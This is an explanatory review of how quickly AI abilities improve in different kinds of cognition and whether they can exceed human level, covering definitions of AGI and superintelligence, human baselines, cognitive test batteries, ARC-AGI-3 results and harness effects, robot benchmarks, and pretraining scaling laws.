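# How fast machine abilities grow across kinds of cognition, and whether they can pass the human level

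## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work people need thought to do. Researchers who try to measure its progress repeatedly ask two questions, which people often confuse in public debate. The first is whether reasoning, memory, perception, planning and other kinds of mental work improve at the same speed when developers enlarge their systems. The second is whether a system that has caught up with people at some kind of work keeps improving or levels off there.

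Whether abilities grow at the same rate and whether they can pass the human level are logically independent questions. Abilities could grow at different rates and all stall at the human level, or grow at the same rate and pass it. In practice, though, the rates affect how we should ask about the limit, because abilities that grow at different rates reach the human level at different times, so machines would not overtake people on a single date. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first system that matches an ordinary person across the board to be superhuman on many tasks already.

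A cognitive category is a kind of mental work, such as reasoning or memory, that researchers can test separately. A system has an uneven profile if it is far above people in some categories and far below them in others. Many researchers call this jaggedness. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the word has a finer-grained sense and describes a model that answers one question correctly but fails on another that looks nearly the same.

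METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found differences between kinds of ability in measurements from November 2026, published as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are differences in level. Judgement could lag far behind coding and still be growing just as fast, so comparing their growth rates requires repeated measurement.

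### What "superhuman" leaves open

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone working on paper, but most of that lead disappears if the person also has a calculator. The chess engine Stockfish is a stronger case because it beats even the best players in the world, the rules fix the task, and a clock fixes the time, though it is superior only at chess.

A language model, which learns from text and can answer questions or write programs, is harder to place. It can draft a short essay in seconds, which no person can do, but a professional with a week to spare might still write a better one. METR ran into this problem with AI agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. It set six models to work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of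 human ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the same agent can be better value than people on a small budget and worse on a large one. METR estimated that the break-even point ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

A claim of superhuman performance has a definite meaning only if it specifies the task, the people in the comparison, the time or money allowed, and the tools on each side. The human range on a task runs from the performance of a beginner or ordinary adult to that of the best living person. Superhuman means better than that best person on a stated task. Many papers use the word more loosely, sometimes for a system that has outscored a few paid volunteers.

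### Whom the machine has to beat

Researchers use "human level" to mean the ability of the median adult, the best individual, or a large coordinated group of experts. Much of the disagreement over whether human-level AI has arrived, or is near, comes from people using different definitions.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is an influential attempt to put the bars in order. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's grid combines depth, which is how well a system performs compared with people, and breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples in the grid date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call their placement approximate.

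| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
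| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (would be superintelligence) |

Above level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard for English writing is the median among fluent, literate adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On an organic chemistry question, the median adult can do little more than guess, while the median chemist knows the answer, so a machine that falls between them is well above or well below "the median human" depending on which group is used.

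The grid has weak points. A system earns its level by meeting the standard on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. Two systems at the same level can therefore be strong and weak at very different tasks. The grid also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five in 2025, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. For example, the grid puts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at level 4, one step below superhuman, but Genewein and colleagues count it as superhuman in its one domain. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the Morris and the Genewein papers.

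Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "Competent" in the grid. Other definitions are much stricter. One collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to exceed the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which most people would call superintelligence.

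Superintelligence means being superhuman on nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions also require the system to beat large groups of people. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) this way, as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated bodies of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. They give the example of tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

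The definition limits people to 2010 technology because they become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, a standard based on human performance would keep moving, and in the extreme case a group of people could match any superintelligence by first building one. Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition on which a system counts as superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They set it aside because it puts the bar even higher and could wrongly suggest that people would have become obsolete.

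Nobody can run the ten-year comparison, because it would take hundreds of thousands of person-years of work on one problem, about the effort of an entire research field. The nearest real substitute is the record of what such fields have achieved. Evidence comparing a system with the best individual is far easier to collect, but a system could outperform that individual on many tasks and still be well short of ASI in this sense.

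### How a present-day model is made

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides this process into stages. In the stage called pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, most of them made by people, and learns to predict them. After each error, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations in a run its training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations).

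Post-training then refines the model. An important part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs rather than examples to copy. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. Developers call the second kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

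Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. So-called reasoning systems use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They have been trained to do this well. According to the same report, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute.

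This shift bears on both questions. Automatic checks exist for code and mathematics but hardly at all for choosing a research direction, which is a reason to expect different categories to improve at different rates. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so the model might be expected to stay near the level of its sources. Learning from a checker doesn't impose that limit, because the checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it.

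### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between those systems. A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, and nearly every claim that a machine has "passed humans" relies on one.

Such baselines can be poor. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding on which the leading systems had beaten the human score in six. On almost every test, people had answered only a sample of the questions given to the machines, in the worst case about 3%. One test averaged individuals' scores, but most of the others took a majority vote among several workers, which measures the performance of a group rather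 than a person. Workers on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to be careful. These baselines are weaker than the one in chess, where programs had to play Garry Kasparov.

Low pay and careless recruitment of human participants make the machine look better by comparison. Using human judgements as the answer key causes the opposite error, because a system more accurate than its judges loses marks wherever they were wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a statistical method for estimating true accuracy from imperfect human labels, and concludes that several language models had very probably surpassed people on the tasks it re-examined. That conclusion depends on the method's assumptions, but any test whose answer key comes from people cannot, taken at face value, show performance better than theirs.

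Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and machines with the same instructions, response format and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Burnell and colleagues point out that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability, so even with a careful baseline, a system that beats everyone in the sample may still be within the human range.

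### Three yardsticks for growth

Scaling means increasing the computation, data or model size used to build or run a system. Researchers use three measures to describe how quickly ability grows with scaling.

The first terms describe inputs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts performance from the amount of computation, data or model size. Because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, many analysts prefer to measure effective compute, which adjusts the raw amount of computation upward for such improvements. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the total stock of effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, and 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is 11.25, which they round down. They stress that each factor is uncertain. The estimate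 also doesn't show how much ability the extra compute adds. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold annual growth produces only linear progress.

Test scores measure ability more directly, but a rise from 50% to 60% on one benchmark need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%, let alone a rise on a different benchmark. Memory may seem to improve faster than planning only because the memory test had more easy items left. Composite scales reduce this problem for overall ability, but they merge the categories into one score. An example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

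The third yardstick is human working time. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds on software tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

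Hours are easy to understand, but equal multiples of them are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the machines than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale also excludes problems that no human can solve, because a task has a human working time only if some human can finish it, so a long horizon shows endurance on work that people can do.

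### Which evidence answers which question

Evidence on how fast machine abilities grow comes mainly from tests that both people and machines take, controlled experiments, and trends across released models. Cognitive tests show that machine abilities are uneven at one date, but they show growth rates only when researchers repeat them on successive systems. Pretraining experiments that fit a separate scaling law to each domain isolate the effect of added inputs on performance. Benchmark trends and time horizons describe the systems people use, but they mix the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and more inference compute.

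Showing whether machines keep improving past the human range requires evidence that can register performance above it. Games with a winner, contests with leading experts, and problems that no human has solved can all provide this. Past cases of machines overtaking people show how long they took to cross the human range and whether progress slowed near the top. Experiments on learning beyond human examples test one way machines might surpass people. Theoretical arguments concern how far performance on a task can exceed the best person's. Expert forecasts cover both questions, but they are informed expectations and so depend on the quality of all the other evidence.

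## Cognitive tests given to machines

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, but the tests alone don't show how many abilities there are. A vocabulary quiz, for example, looks different from both a maze and a reading passage. So psychologists compare which people do well on which tests. Researchers have since applied this method, and the tests that came out of it, to language models.

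### How psychologists divide ability

Suppose five people take four tests, each with a maximum of 20 points. The scores are invented.

| Person | Vocabulary | Reading | Mental rotation | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.98 here, and so do mazes and mental rotation (picturing a shape after it is turned). A verbal test and a spatial test correlate less, at 0.60 to 0.70. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that find a few hidden scores, called factors, that would produce such a pattern. Principal-component analysis, a closely related method, gives one overall score here, high for A and low for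 E, that accounts for about 82% of the variation. A contrast between words and shapes accounts for nearly all the rest, and it distinguishes D, who is average with words and poor with shapes.

Real scores are noisier, but they have the same structure. People who score above average on one mental test tend to do so on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing beneath it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, beneath those. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call this the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite its critics. Since around 2000, publishers have used it as the basis for almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give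 to individuals.

### Do machine abilities rise and fall together?

Factor analysis works equally well on the test scores of language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, and the analysis found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters (adjustable weights) scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. In 2023, Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and three co-authors had reported a result that sounds different. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

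These findings conflict less than they seem to. The invented table has both a general factor and a division between words and shapes, and which of the two an analyst stresses depends partly on the choice of tests and method. A 2025 principal-component analysis by Epoch AI gave a similar result. Nearly all the benchmarks shared one component, and a smaller component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models were relatively good at acting through software and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

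The general factor is harder to interpret in machines. Suppose A in the table is a new model from a rich laboratory and E is an old one from a poor laboratory. A's developer could afford more computation, text, images and practice problems in every subject, so A would beat E on all four tests even if nothing inside the model connected its handling of words with its handling of shapes. Similarly, wealthy schools tend to have both better orchestras and better football teams, but people don't infer a common talent for music and football. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, along with a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, for the finding that many abilities correlate highly with pretraining compute. This finding fits the resource explanation, but it would also fit a shared mechanism if computation improved that mechanism. To distinguish the two explanations, developers would need to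 train one ability and check whether the others change.

Even a perfect general factor would not show how fast each ability grows. If three successive models scored 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 2, 5 and 8 in memory, the correlation would be 1, even though mathematics gained 60 points and memory only 6. Correlation does not measure the size of the gains. It also requires scores to vary, so an ability at which every model scores zero drops out of the analysis. To find such an ability, researchers must give machines a broad battery of tests and examine each score separately.

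### Ten domains, scored for two models

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on a battery of cognitive tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide the adult's abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system that scored 100 would be an AGI.

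| Domain | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
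| Long-term memory storage | remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas fluently, not making facts up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising, drawing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This is direct evidence of unequal growth. Over the same two years, reasoning rose by 7 points and mathematics by 6, while storage, retrieval and speed didn't change. But about 12 of the 30 points gained overall come from tests that need images or sound, and GPT-4, as the test treated it, could neither see nor hear. Much of that increase came from adding new inputs and outputs to the product. The gains in reasoning and mathematics are better evidence that existing abilities improved.

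Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new information and retain it. A tester might mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the afternoon, or ask for a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this domain. Training stores information in a model's weights, but these normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

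Developers work around the model's lack of long-term memory by putting whole codebases or past conversations into a very long context, the text the model can take into account at one time, or by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that a long context is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up over weeks. They suggest a component that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience. The memory score of zero depends partly on what counts as memory, and someone who cared only whether the assistant still knew the address in the afternoon might give credit for good notes.

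The models have a different problem in retrieval because they invent facts. Both got 4 of the 6 points for fluency, such as listing many uses of a pencil, but none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, and a good answer has to point this out.

The total should count for less than the individual rows. It depends on the weights within domains, where planning is worth 1 point in the whole battery and generating images and video is worth 3, and on weighting the domains equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is a choice. They warn that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the full profile. The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can apply by hand, so two graders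 may give different scores. This format makes the scores less precise, but it also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions.

The battery cannot measure ability above the level of a highly proficient educated adult. GPT-5 met that standard in mathematics and scored the maximum of 10, but a much better model would get the same score. The scores are also old for such a fast-moving field. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026.

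### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues developed the Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 partly because they thought some earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, left out parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their list of faculties draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as test scores. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

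The lists only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. The DeepMind list counts movement as part of generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills. A machine's profile can therefore look more or less uneven depending on which list the tester uses.

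The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad suite of tasks, each aimed at a single faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. Second, they give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Third, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each of the ten faculties and plot these percentages as a profile. The profile would clearly show if a system was above the median on nine faculties but far below it on the tenth. Unlike raw scores, percentiles can also be compared across faculties such as memory and reasoning.

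The profiles in the paper are hypothetical illustrations. Burnell and colleagues judged that existing tests left large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that many of the good tests were public and so open to contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one winner, zxsimon, describes taking a track prize for an entry on executive functions. The contest asked only for tests, so a full profile would still need the human sample.

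Burnell and colleagues also want testers to assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the system's parts and users never interact with the model alone. They admit that this makes the same model more or less "intelligent" depending on the software around it, which became a practical problem in 2026.

### ARC-AGI, a weakness that shrank in months

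ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By December 2025, the highest ARC-AGI-2 score that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

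ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people who have never seen a game play it, and the second-best of them sets the baseline. For each level the score is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)²

with a ceiling of 1, and later levels count for more. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for the level. People solved all 135 games, while no leading model reached 1%. In the figures first published, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%.

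Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed little at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% in May. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest figure, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, is second-hand and comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. All these scores are from ARC Prize's standard set-up.

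Some of the steepness comes from the formula. A machine that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, and one that needed only 25% more than the baseline would score 64%. Once a model can finish the levels, cutting wasted moves therefore raises its score quickly. But the models also became more capable. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and ARC Prize describes Astra working out a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That beats a typical first-time player, but beating the best person after practice would be much harder, and because the score is capped, it would not show whether a model had done so.

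Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes back its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with this adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. So most of the gap comes from how well a model can resume its earlier work. This resembles the storage problem Hendrycks and colleagues identified, but over minutes instead of days.

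The standard figures are better for comparing companies or tracing progress over time, while the adapter figures are closer to what a customer can get. Standard scores rose from under 1% to about 80% in nine months. Faisal gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% in the standard harness, about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.5% with an adapter, less than 3 points behind. OpenAI complained in July that the official set-up discarded its model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with two of OpenAI's own settings. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them, but that harnesses built for the benchmark were not. A result reported by The Decoder supports his distinction. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6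 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

ARC-AGI is meant to measure *reasoning on unfamiliar problems*, but its games stop being unfamiliar once developers can practise on similar ones. The foundation's technical report on the previous year, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), had already concluded that the reasoning of leading models remained tied to what their knowledge covered, and that this produced new forms of contamination. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though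 his test can't establish what Anthropic did. Models probably gained considerable real skill at exploring rule-governed games, but the benchmark probably overstates how well that skill transfers.

### Weaknesses in late 2026

ARC Prize doesn't regard a full score as proof of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this is because the games are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most of life. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 about inventing new ideas, which it regards as a remaining gap.

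Household work shows a larger gap. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced, and each had five practice runs per task. All nine earned full marks for steering through a warehouse. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and that they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the persistent problem. When a robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without closing its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. It can play a toy piano and scores 70.3% in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

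The models may not be responsible for the whole failure. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, a company called Robocurve changed the control software and left Astra unchanged. The arms stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts before the change and 10 of 10 after it, in about a quarter of the time. As with the puzzle games, the score reflects both the model and its equipment. The contrast with the warehouse task is still stark, and the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which excludes motor skills, would have missed it. The other weakness recorded that autumn was METR's finding that models design poor evaluations. That weakness concerns judgement, which neither list of ten treats as a separate category.

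### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists ask people to repeat digits backwards because those who do well at it also tend to do well at many other tasks that require holding information in mind. Researchers established this link by testing people, whose brains work in broadly similar ways. A computer program can repeat a million digits backwards and be unable to do anything else. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a machine has the wider ability, and researchers have to establish the link separately for machines.

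In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a version of this objection to Centaur, a language model that its makers proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. The makers had trained it further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's choices well. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that it was trained to do that. On one standard decision task, they found that other language models without this training predicted people's choices about as well when given a description of the task to consult. They call it the "ascription fallacy" to conclude from human-level results that a machine gets them in a human way, since different processes can produce the same results.

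This is convincing as an argument about mechanisms, but it does less to weaken claims about ability. Burnell and colleagues say outright that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. If the question is whether machines will outdo people at planning, a machine that plans in an alien way still counts. The mechanism does matter when predicting performance on untried tasks, because the human pattern of abilities may mislead. For example, a person who can do calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage.

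In practice, researchers can check whether scores carry over to new questions and tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar but distinct ones, and Burnell and colleagues want several tasks of different formats for each faculty. Zhou and colleagues (2025) went further with a method called ADeLe, which rates each test question on 18 scales for how much it demands of abilities such as attention or quantitative reasoning. For each model and scale, it then finds the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. They applied it to 15 language models and 63 tasks, and reported that the resulting profiles predicted success on new tasks better than statistical predictors that ignored the demands. A profile that predicts success on new tasks is informative whether or not the machine resembles a person. The Witness results suggest that an ARC-AGI-3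 score alone is a weaker guide, since predictions based on it would have overestimated the improvement Ning found in Opus 5 by a wide margin.

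## How returns to pretraining differ by domain and skill

Released models differ in many ways at once. In a controlled pretraining experiment, researchers train every model themselves with the same recipe and vary only its size and the amount of training data.

### The scaling-law experiment

The experiment measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

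Researchers can predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once by training a family of small models and fitting a curve to their final losses. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made this method famous in 2020. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts their finding that loss fell as a power law in compute, data and model size, so that each tenfold increase in compute, for example, cut the loss by the same percentage. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small training runs to plan much larger ones.

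At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis they fixed nine compute budgets and spent each on models of several sizes, giving the smaller models more text. At every budget the losses formed a valley, with the best model somewhere in the middle. They also fitted a single formula to their results:

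L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

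Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier study's training schedule, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

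Their advice was sound, but the constants in their formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the results too coarsely. The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

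The old constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two analyses. The new constants imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio barely changes as compute grows, because the two exponents are almost equal.

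The corrected formula gives a price for improvement. For Chinchilla the three terms are

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974 (rounded).

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times as much of it allows both N and D to grow by √10, or about 3.16. That gives a model with 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, whose loss would be

1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921.

Ten times the computation lowers the loss by less than 3%, because most of the loss is unavoidable for any model. The avoidable part falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, and another tenfold increase would again remove about a third of what remained.

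Such a small change in loss is hard to translate into ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which require little thought, like the "of" in "because of". A large improvement on the few tokens that complete a calculation barely moves the average. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) further trained picture-generating models to classify objects. Classification kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the loss on generating pictures had nearly stopped falling.

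Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model needs far more text and a larger training budget to reach the same loss, but it costs less to run, which matters more to a company with many users.

### Text, images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained one architecture on several kinds of data and fitted a separate curve to each. The table gives their exponents for compute and the fall in loss that each implies for a tenfold increase in compute. The percentages refer to the avoidable part of the loss, except for text.

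| Data | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Computer-generated mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | 31% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Text | 0.048 | 10% of the whole loss |

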